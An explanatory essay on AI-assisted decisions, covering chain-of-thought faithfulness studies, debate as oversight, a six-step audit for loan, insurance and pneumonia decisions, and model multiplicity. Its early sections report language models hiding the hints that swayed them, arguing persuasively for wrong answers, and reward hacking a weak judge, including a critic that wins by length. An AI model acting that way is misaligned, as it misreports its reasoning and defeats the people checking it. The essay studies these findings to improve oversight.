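The evidence that explanations improve individual decisions is poor. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 370 studies of people who made decisions with AI. About half of the studies provided explanations, which did not significantly improve the decisions. The paper also proves that an explanation computed from a case's data and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can only help people make better use of information they already had. This can help a busy loan officer, but only if she knows what to do with the information the explanation points to.

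### What a language model writes about its reasoning

A chain of thought reads like an explanation of the answer that follows it. To test whether that explanation is faithful, researchers plant a hint in the prompt.

1. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
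4. They read the reasoning in those cases to see whether it mentions the hint.

In *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints pointed to one of the three wrong answers, picked at random. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor with expertise in the subject. Others referred to an automatic grader or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the professor's answer and then derives it from biology without mentioning the professor, its reasoning leaves out what made it switch.

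A model can give different answers to the same question, so a single switch to the hinted answer is weak evidence that the hint caused it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) therefore samples up to 500 answers to each question with the hint and up to 500 without it. Suppose the hint suggests C, and the model answers C in 10 of 500 samples without the hint and 260 of 500 with it. Chance accounts for about 10 of the 260, so the hint influenced about 250. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 50 of these, then the hint influenced about 200 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention it.

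*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) summarises tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Two studies in 2023 showed that written reasoning often justifies an answer after the fact. In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that newer reasoning models also rarely mention the hints that influence them. In 2026 Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple detectors on a model's internal activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the detectors predicted whether it would use a hint as accurately as a second language model that read the whole chain of thought.

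The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which advanced models sometimes answered "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and gave reasoning for each answer. At least one of the two arguments must be bad, even if it looks good on its own.

The reasoning steps that a model writes can influence its answer even when its explanation to the user leaves them out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted false thoughts into models' reasoning, such as a note to avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. These thoughts changed the answers, but the models' explanations to the user didn't include them.

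If a model's explanation leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, the rest of the reasoning can still be true. Any short explanation omits most of what influenced it, and a doctor who explains a diagnosis seldom mentions the colleague who first suggested it. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that chains of thought can be highly informative even when they are "unfaithful" in this sense. This is plausible when a problem is too long for the model to solve without writing down the steps, but less plausible for a judgement that needs no written steps, such as whether an applicant seems reliable.

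*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found that faithfulness also depends on where and how the hint reaches the model, so a good result in one test may not carry over to another. Training can help. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a model trained with its method mentions the hint, while a model trained with an older method adopts the same wrong answer without mentioning it. Automatic detection is less promising because, according to *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), the usual measures fail when the model is wrong, which is when decision-makers most need them.

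A novice can learn little from a language model's fluency about whether its answer is right, because the model may also argue convincingly for wrong answers. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is as likely to be right as wrong, and then reads a convincing argument for it. If the model produces convincing arguments for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, the reader should now be only 60% sure that the answer is right. If it did so for only 5% of wrong answers, the reader could be about 95% sure.

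### Letting two models argue

Debate is meant to make wrong answers harder to defend. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two models answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge who knows less than either model then picks the winner, and each model's only objective is to win. The method depends on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

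In one example, two models debate before a judge where someone should go on holiday. The first suggests Alaska and the second suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears everything about Alaska and Bali, but if both models are good enough, they go straight to the point that decides the choice.

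An arithmetic example shows how much a weak judge could learn in this way. Suppose a model claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. Its opponent asks how many there are up to 50 and how many from 51 to 100. The true figures are 15 and 10, so to reach 26 the first model has to give a false figure for one half. The opponent points to that half, and they divide it again in the same way. After at most seven halvings, the first model must claim that a particular number is prime when it isn't, perhaps 91, and the judge only has to see that 91 is 7 × 13. For the primes up to a billion, 30 halvings would be enough. Irving and colleagues prove that a limited judge who watches perfect players can settle a class of problems almost certainly larger than the class whose written solutions the judge could check alone.

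Sam Bowman, who has worked on debate at Anthropic, explains in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that the hope is for the human to fully understand why an answer is correct, without deferring much to the model. If that worked, a machine would supply understanding as well as correct answers.

### How human and model judges do

Most experiments compare debate with a single adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human judges did better with debate when the debaters could quote from a text the judges could not read. Some of that benefit probably came from the quoted evidence rather than the arguments, since later studies found smaller gains when the judges could read the text too.

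Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. After a session with a single adviser, it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. The single adviser did the most harm to people who had started out right, about half of whom changed their minds when it argued for the wrong answer. The advantage of debate was 15 points among people who accepted the consensus. Among the sceptics it was about 5 points, which could be chance.

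*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, with 507 people as judges and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. The questions concerned little-known technologies, and the researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Polling several judges after the debate and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another brought no further improvement.

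These gains are real, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers. Someone who asked the debating model for its honest opinion might well have done better. Developers train such models to be truthful, so Carro and colleagues had to add a rule to stop the two copies drifting towards the same position. But asking for the model's opinion would be deference, which debate is meant to make unnecessary. More encouragingly, judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. By contrast, the puzzle-solvers who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot were no less confident when it misled them.

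Model judges gave mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation based on tests with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a second criticised it or agreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less than it did without a critic.

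With only five pairings this is a hypothesis, but it matches the experiments on people. A judge who accepts a criticism without checking it is just deferring to a different machine. Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent criticism gave almost all the benefit and that further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so the method can be used with much less computation.

Developers can also use debate while training a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model judged its solution correct. The model soon learned to win approval for wrong solutions, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with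 72.6% without the critic. The critic needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The assumption that lies are harder to defend held only after the researchers stopped the critic from winning through length.

### Arguments too long to check

A more basic problem appeared when people played the debaters. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes debates about physics questions in which a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error.

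They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater who claims it is prime could pick some X and argue that the number has no factor below X and none above X. The honest debater knows one of the two statements is false, but cannot tell which without factoring the number. The honest debater could still explain why factoring a number is so much harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano therefore do not think this trick would fool a judge, though the physics arguments were harder to expose.

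Checking steps at random helps only with some arguments. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a single false step would invalidate it. A judge who checks 20 steps has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. But if it takes at least 100 false steps to make the conclusion wrong, the same 20 checks have about an 88% chance of finding a false step when the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate lets people trust arguments that are short, or robust enough to be right unless they contain many errors. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument. An expert's confidence often rests on experience and concepts that a layperson lacks, and an argument that a layperson could follow may be extremely long.

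*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims. A second model gives each smaller claim a probability and does not have to find the flaw. The first model must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither model can locate the error, the second model wins, so the burden falls on the model that made the argument.

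As a result, some true arguments lose. If ten claims must all hold and each is 99% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, assuming the claims are independent. If the challenger puts each at 93%, the conclusion drops to about 48%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because they think people should distrust a conclusion that is so sensitive to small changes in many uncertain judgements. They proved that the method works under stated assumptions, including that true claims have at least one argument that is not so sensitive. The proof doesn't show that real models and judges meet those assumptions.

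### A lead, a partial check or a reason

An explanation of a score is best treated as a lead. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability work by the decisions it makes possible. If an attribution assigns 0.125 of the 0.21 to an applicant's debts, the officer can easily decide to check the debts first. If the recorded debt figure is wrong, she has found a mistake that the score alone would not have shown her. If the figure is right, the 0.125 is still no reason to refuse the applicant, because it is a share of a model output, and an argument that includes it depends on the model as much as the score does.

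A counterfactual can be slightly more useful, because an officer who tests it also partly checks the model. She may find that the model's output depends on something it shouldn't, but the test won't show whether the loan is a good one.

An opponent's criticism is a partial check on an argument. A specific objection, such as that the largest debt ends next month, is useful whether a person or a machine raises it, because the reader can confirm it in the file. The absence of an objection is much less useful. It is some evidence that the argument is sound when the argument is short and the critic is known to be good at finding errors in arguments of that kind, but almost none when the argument is long and one bad step would invalidate it.

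Only a written argument can itself be a reason for a decision, and it can be one even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer. Suppose a language model recommended refusing a loan because of a hint in the branch manager's email, but wrote that the repayments would take two thirds of the applicant's income. If the loan officer confirms that figure, and the bank's rules forbid such repayments, the refusal is correct whatever prompted it. The hidden hint still matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with the next applicant. But an unfaithful argument loses only the support it had from coming from the model, and the officer has to judge the rest on its merits.

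## Rebuilding the argument without the model

A loan officer can check a figure in a machine-written argument against a bank statement. It is harder for her to tell whether the case for refusing would hold up if she had never seen the model's recommendation. The six-step audit below is a way to find out for a single decision. It combines methods tested on doctors, students and online volunteers with one that engineers use for dangerous equipment. The studies tested the steps singly or in pairs, so nobody yet knows how well all six work together.

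### Six steps

Suppose an insurer's model gives a claim for a stolen camera a 0.87 chance of being fraudulent. A claims handler has to decide whether to refuse it.

1. Record a judgment before seeing the output. The handler reads the file and writes down what she would do, how sure she is, her main reason and what would change her mind. She would pay, because the claimant has a police report and a receipt. If she had no idea, she would write that.
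2. Write the decision as premises and a conclusion. She now opens the score and a language model's summary of the file, which both favour refusal, and sets out the argument for refusing. (a) The claimant bought the policy 19 days before the theft. (b) The receipt carries a date after the theft. (c) The receipt is a forgery. (d) The policy lets the insurer refuse a claim that relies on a forged document. (e) The model puts the chance of fraud at 0.87. She adds anything else the conclusion depends on, however obvious it seems.
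3. Strike out every premise that only the output supports. She deletes (e), and also (c), because her only ground for it is the summary. An explanation of the score would have to go too, because, as Guo and colleagues proved, it contains no further evidence.
4. Try to support every premise from the facts of the case, accepted theory, rules or independent data. Data are independent if they would have been the same whatever the model had returned. The file supports (a) and (b), and the policy supports (d). For (c) she phones the shop, which has no record of the sale.
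5. Argue the opposite conclusion with equal effort. She spends as long on the case for paying as she spent on the case for refusing. A shop may put a new date on a receipt when it prints a second copy, and small shops lose records. She phones again to ask about both.
6. Have someone else defend the argument under questioning. A colleague who has not seen the score takes the written argument and answers a third person's questions about it. If he has to consult the model, or ask the handler what she meant, a premise is missing.

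### Three possible results

The conclusion doesn't depend on the model if the remaining premises support it. They do if the shop's records are complete and the shop never reprints receipts. The handler can then refuse the claim and give those reasons in her letter. The insurer could stop using the model without having to reopen the case.

An output is essential if the conclusion fails without it but there is good evidence that the model is reliable on cases like this one. Suppose the shop has closed, so nobody can confirm whether the receipt is forged. Last year the model scored 1,200 claims above 0.8, and investigators who did not see the scores found fraud in 1,020 of them, or 85%. The handler can put the score back into the argument along with this record. Together they are a good reason to interview the claimant but a poor reason to refuse him, because refusing everyone with such a score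 would have turned away 180 honest people last year.

Relying on an output can be acceptable because people do it all the time, as when a doctor acts on a blood count from a laboratory. Refusing to do so would also mean rejecting correct answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. If they had always followed the advice, they would have been right in about 11 more trials in every 100. More detailed displays of the advice did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.

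A handler who relies on the output should write down what kinds of claims the insurer tested the model on, why this claim is one of those kinds, and why the output answers the question she has to decide. She should also tell the claimant that the decision depends on the model, because otherwise he has no reason to mention any fact that makes his case unusual.

The conclusion is unsupported if it depends on the model's output and nobody has good evidence that the model is reliable for this kind of case. It may still be true, but the handler should not act on it. She can gather more facts, pass the file to someone who knows more, or choose the option that is easiest to undo.

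Many people will find it hard to stop at that point. In two studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people working without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. Merely being able to consult an AI nearly eliminated these abstentions. In a later study, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Anyone with less than an even chance of being right would have done better to abstain, but the money did not make people significantly more willing to do so. An insurer that wants honest audits should therefore list "not established" on the form as an ordinary answer and not penalise handlers for choosing it.

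### A patient with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains how researchers discovered that models rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk, the case that Durán and London discuss. In the mid-1990s a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. Another program in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying.

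The project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real, because patients with asthma usually received intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk summary published by the American science association AAAS, adds that these patients probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

Suppose a hospital had adopted one of the networks. A woman with pneumonia and asthma arrives, and the network puts her risk of dying at 7%. About 11% of the patients in the records died, so this counts as low, and the hospital's rule is to treat low-risk patients at home.

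Before seeing the score, the doctor writes that she would admit the woman, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. She then sets out the argument for sending the woman home.

- (a) The patient has pneumonia and asthma.
- (b) The network puts her risk of dying at 7%.
- (c) The hospital treats patients at home if they would be at low risk there.
- (d) Her risk of dying at home would also be about 7%.

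Nobody had stated (d), but the conclusion does not follow without it. The doctor strikes out (b), which also removes (d), since nothing else supports (d).

She finds the error at the fourth step, when she looks for independent support for (d). The 7% comes from patients treated in hospital, most of them in intensive care. To support (d), she would need records of similar patients who stayed at home, and there are hardly any. The network predicts what happens to such patients under the usual treatment, not what would happen to this woman if the doctor sent her home.

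Some invented numbers show how large the gap could be. Let r₁ be the risk of dying with intensive care, r₀ the risk at home, and t the share of past patients with asthma who received intensive care. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the risk in the records is

t × r₁ + (1 − t) × r₀.

With r₁ at 6%, r₀ at 25% and t at 95%, the records show a risk of 7%, but the woman's risk at home would be 25%. The two figures agree only if no past patients received intensive care or if that care made no difference.

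When the doctor argues for admitting the woman instead, the low predicted risk of death supports that conclusion. Patients like her seldom died when they received intensive care, which is some evidence that she should receive it. The doctor can justify admission without the model, using what doctors know about asthma, but has no support for sending her home.

The doctor could discover this without opening the network or even knowing that it used asthma. That matters because the project's team had decided against the networks for fear of similar patterns they could not see. They worried, for example, that pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, so a network would rate them as safe to send home. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern for asthma but gave it a weight they could change. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable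 model on records of 14,199 patients, it rated asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. They suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained the last two as well.

Changing the weight does not supply the missing premise. With the asthma weight set to zero, the model would give the woman the same rating as a similar patient without asthma, although her doctors think she is in more danger.

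Taken strictly, (d) is doubtful for every patient, because the records describe patients under the care they received. Admitting everyone for that reason would do harm, since hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. But (d) is more doubtful for some patients than for others. If past patients like a healthy 25-year-old received little in hospital except antibiotics they could have taken at home, the records are a fair guide to her risk at home.

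The same premise is missing in other uses of risk scores. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) discusses QRISK3, which British family doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, drugs that help prevent heart disease. QRISK3 estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, but its developers did not account for people in the data who started taking statins during those ten years. Someone may therefore get a low score because similar people were later treated.

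A New Zealand model gives one woman an 11% risk of heart disease and stroke over five years if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The difference probably arises because people who take the medication had worse blood pressure to begin with, so it is not a good reason for her to stop taking it.

To support a premise like (d), someone has to estimate the risk under each option separately, as with the radiotherapy patients. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) warns that the risk without treatment is hard to estimate. Randomised trials estimate these risks most directly, but many are small and exclude the patients a doctor is likely to see. The alternative is to estimate the risks from ordinary records, using assumptions about what caused what. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) proposes one such method, which predicts how a patient's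 condition would develop under different future treatments. If researchers showed that such a model was reliable for patients like this woman, a decision to send her home could rest on its output.

### Deciding before looking

Recording a judgment first partly protects people from wrong advice, but makes them more reluctant to accept correct advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice and explanation at once chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or ask before seeing the advice were right 27% of the time, with no significant difference between the three methods. People without any AI were right 49% of the time. Across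 all the meals, delaying the advice made no difference to accuracy.

People can also abandon their first judgment as soon as they see the model's output. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people in Spain judged defendants from witness statements. In the one case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the 74 people who judged before seeing its verdict were correct, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. After the first group saw the wrong verdict, only 43% gave the correct final answer, so at least 17 people had abandoned a correct judgment without learning anything new about the case. A written record of the first judgment would let a reviewer notice the change and ask which fact had caused it.

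In the two cases where the AI was right, 35% of the people who judged alone were correct both times, compared with 63% of those who had seen the AI's verdict.

Experts are more inclined to stick to their first answer. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, which was about 5% of the answers where the AI disagreed. This protected them from some of the AI's mistakes, but the AI alone was correct on about 94% of the findings and these radiologists on about 90%.

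*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 American doctors. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, which was not a significant overall difference. Both groups did better than doctors without AI, who scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The first judgment shows what the decision-maker concluded from the facts alone, but it should not take priority merely because it came first. If the model's output differs, she should go through the remaining steps for both conclusions.

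She should also keep her judgment out of the prompt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that the doctors' answers had influenced it. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), agreement from an AI may make people surer of a first guess when other explanations are still plausible. That agreement is even weaker evidence if the AI has already read the guess.

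### Having to give reasons

The best evidence that writing out an argument helps comes from a university data science course. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) compared 129 students in two groups. Each student drafted a research proposal and received eight suggestions from the language model GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to make four of them flawed. One flawed suggestion recommended an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, and another drew a conclusion that did not follow. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the flawed ones, while students who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41%. The group that wrote justifications accepted 86% of the sound suggestions, compared with 81% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

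Having students decide on each suggestion separately had little effect on how many accepted all eight. The share was 31% among students who accepted or rejected suggestions one by one without giving reasons, 32% among those who could accept everything at once, and 16% among those who had to give reasons.

Many of the students' reasons were shallow. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", or repeated the AI's claims about their benefits. Only 14 students questioned whether the invented theory was true. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it, and that objection would not stop them from accepting a false theory that supported their hypothesis.

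The experiment cannot separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Being asked for reasons may also have made students suspect a trap, though suspicion alone should have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than in ordinary use, and the researchers did not test whether the revised proposals were better. Still, the shallow reasons show why the audit strikes out premises as well as asking for them. The remark that a suggestion is "worth adding" is supported only by the suggestion, so the audit would strike it out.

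The kind of question also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced over-reliance the most, without making the work more demanding. Asking what would happen if a key step changed was less effective, although users thought it more helpful. These results support searching for unstated premises, which exposed the error in the pneumonia case. But asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse, so an audit with six steps may not make people more careful than a shorter one.

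Engineers have more experience defending such arguments to others. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must produce a safety case, a structured argument that the installation is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The writers divide the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a test, a calculation or an inspection. Reviewers then question the evidence and the links between the claims.

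Safety cases can fail when the people involved have already made up their minds. In 2006 a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of successful flights must be safe, and treated the work as paperwork. They had the main parts of the six-step audit, a written argument and an outside reviewer, but nobody tried hard to argue that the aircraft was dangerous.

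### Reasons found after the fact

People can sincerely invent reasons for a decision. In a Swedish experiment from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly handed over the photograph that the person had rejected. Most people did not notice, and explained why they had chosen it. A handler who has seen a score of 0.87 may likewise come up with reasons for refusal and believe that those reasons persuaded her. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) cites a warning about reasoning backward in this way, from a recommendation to the data.

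For a single decision, it does not matter when the reviewer thought of a justifying reason, such as a forged receipt. But a reviewer who searches long enough will find something suspicious in almost any file. Suppose a file contains 20 facts, and each has a 10% chance of looking suspicious when the claimant is honest. If the facts are independent, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

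The handler can guard against this by asking whether the insurer treats the fact as a reason in other cases. If it paid most of last year's claims on policies less than three weeks old, the 19 days are not her reason for refusing this one. If she read about the 19 days before seeing the score and thought nothing of them, she should also be able to say what has changed.

A language model makes it easier to invent reasons, because it can search the file and write a plausible argument for either side in seconds. Committing to an answer before seeing the model's may not protect people much. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested an AI that explained why its choice was better than the one a person had already made. People followed its wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation did. The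 researchers suspected that the arguments were more persuasive because they addressed each person's answer.

In the audit, only the premises that the handler has supported outside the model count, however convincing the argument is. She can ask the model for the best case for refusing and the best case for paying, without telling it which she prefers. If both read well, she learns to ignore how well they read. She can use both to list the facts she needs to check. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes a similar, psychologist-style proposal by Miller, in which the AI gives evidence for and against a person's own judgment and leaves the conclusion to them. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites studies in which people relied less on wrong predictions when they saw reasons why a prediction might be mistaken.

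A handler could have the model fill in the whole audit. This is harder to hide if the handler has to answer a colleague's questions without access to the model. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, replies written with heavy AI use looked equally good whether or not their writers could explain them afterwards.

### What the audit costs

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer need not add much time. The veterinary radiologists who did so spent about as long on each X-ray as those who saw the AI's findings immediately. The American doctors who answered first took 688 seconds per case and the others took 631, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing down reasons takes longer. Among students who did not simply accept all eight suggestions, those who gave reasons typically took about five minutes, compared with two for those who gave none.

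When time is short, working without the model first can lead to worse decisions. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people seven documents about a company's proposal to a town with contaminated water and asked them to write a reasoned decision. Some could use GPT-4o only in the first third of the time, and others only in the last third. Among people who had ten minutes, early users scored 3.80 points on average and late users 1.86. Among those who had thirty minutes, late users scored 5.77 and early users 4.51, though that difference could be due to chance. These late users' essays were also less one-sided than those of people who had thirty minutes and no AI. An insurer that allows ten minutes per claim may therefore get worse decisions if it tells handlers to start without the model.

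*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. It also cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of the three methods tested for making people think before accepting the AI's recommendation reduced its influence.

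The full audit is best kept for decisions that are hard to undo or disputed, and for a random sample of the rest. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims a year and an audit takes 45 minutes. Auditing every refusal would take 7,500 hours, the work of more than four full-time staff. A random sample of 300 would take 225 hours. If 36 of those refusals were unsupported, the insurer could be fairly confident that between 8% and 16% of all its refusals were unsupported. For routine claims, handlers could at least write down the one premise that connects the output to the action, which would have been enough to reveal the problem in the pneumonia case.

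### Conclusions with no short argument

Some true conclusions cannot be supported by an argument that stands without the model, and Barnes and Christiano suspected that this is the case for many important decisions. A fraud model might detect a faint pattern across hundreds of claims, none of which looks odd by itself. If handlers could act only on arguments that stand without the model, they would catch badly forged receipts but miss organised fraud.

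A conclusion can rest on a model's output if the evidence that the model is reliable is good enough for the action, so an audit does not require rebuilding the argument without the model. The same applies to people. If a radiologist cannot say how she recognises a tumour, her colleagues have only her impression, as they would have only the score from a network. They can rely on her impression to the extent that her past ones have proved right.

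The hardest cases have neither a short argument nor a good record. When a court considers jailing a defendant because of a risk score, it can learn how often people with similar scores reoffended after release. It has much less evidence about the kinds of defendant whom judges almost always jail. If the prosecution cannot argue that such a defendant is dangerous without citing the score, the conclusion is unsupported. In a legal system that presumes innocence, the default is then to release him.

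## Checking the model behind the decision

An insurer that audits one refused claim learns whether that refusal has support, but not whether it should be using this fraud model at all, or whether an equally accurate model would have led it to pay the claim. To answer those questions, an auditor has to look at many cases and at how the insurer chose the model.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

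Suppose a bank trains two models to predict who will repay a loan and tests both on the same 1,000 past borrowers. Each model predicts 900 of them correctly, and both are wrong about the same 60.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 860 | 40 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 60 |

The two models give different results for 80 people. When similar people apply next year, whether they get a loan will depend on which model the bank chooses, and the test gives the bank no reason to prefer either one.

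This is model multiplicity, the existence of several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, gave it an exact form. They start from a baseline model h₀, usually the most accurate one the developers could find, and write R(h) for the share of cases that a model h gets wrong. The competing models are all those of the same general type for which

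R(h) ≤ R(h₀) + ε,

where ε is a small margin. If the baseline is wrong 10% of the time and ε is one percentage point, every model that is wrong at most 11% of the time belongs to the set. Researchers often call it the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of a crime.

The margin should reflect how precisely the bank can measure accuracy. A test on 1,000 people measures an accuracy of 90% to within about 2 points, so another model that scores 89% could easily be more accurate next year.

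Marx and colleagues measure disagreement in two ways. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if the bank replaced the baseline with a single competing model. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one competing model contradicts the baseline. With two models in the set, both figures are 8%. With more models, ambiguity can be far larger than discrepancy, because each competing model may contradict the baseline about different people.

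In an example from the same paper, 100 people fall into four groups of 25, and each of four models is wrong about a different group. Each model is 75% accurate. Any two models disagree about 50 people, so the discrepancy is 50%. For each of the 100 people, one model disagrees with the other three, so the ambiguity is 100%.

The models' accuracy limits how often they can disagree. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, so the discrepancy cannot exceed 2R(h₀) + ε. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time can disagree about at most 20% of people, which happens if their errors never coincide. For two models that are each wrong 1% of the time, the limit is 2%.

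### What the disagreement does to the justification

The bank justifies relying on its model by saying that the model is right about 90% of applicants. Among the 80 disputed applicants it is right about only 40, which is no better than a coin toss. Among the other 920 it is right about 860, or 93.5%. The overall figure hides this difference, just as the accuracy figure for photographs of moles hid the errors on dark skin. But the disputed applicants may have no feature in common that would lead anyone to test them separately.

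The bank cannot justify the disputed refusals by citing its model's record, since another model with the same record would have approved the same people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats this as a ground for appeal. It argues that equally well-supported models give equally well-supported predictions, unless the decision-maker has a good reason to think its own model is better. Disagreement among such models therefore sets a minimum for how often people could rightly contest a decision. In the bank's case, one of the two models must be wrong about each of the 80 applicants, so the bank should expect its own model to be wrong about some 40 of them. An applicant could appeal on this ground only if she knew that a rival model had approved her, and normally only the bank could find that out.

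The cause of the disagreement may be trivial, such as the random numbers used to start the training program. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a coin flip the developer makes while designing the model. The same review notes that changing the model can also invalidate advice to rejected applicants. A woman who spends a year cutting her repayments by 200 a month, because the bank told her this would be enough, may find that the updated model requires something else.

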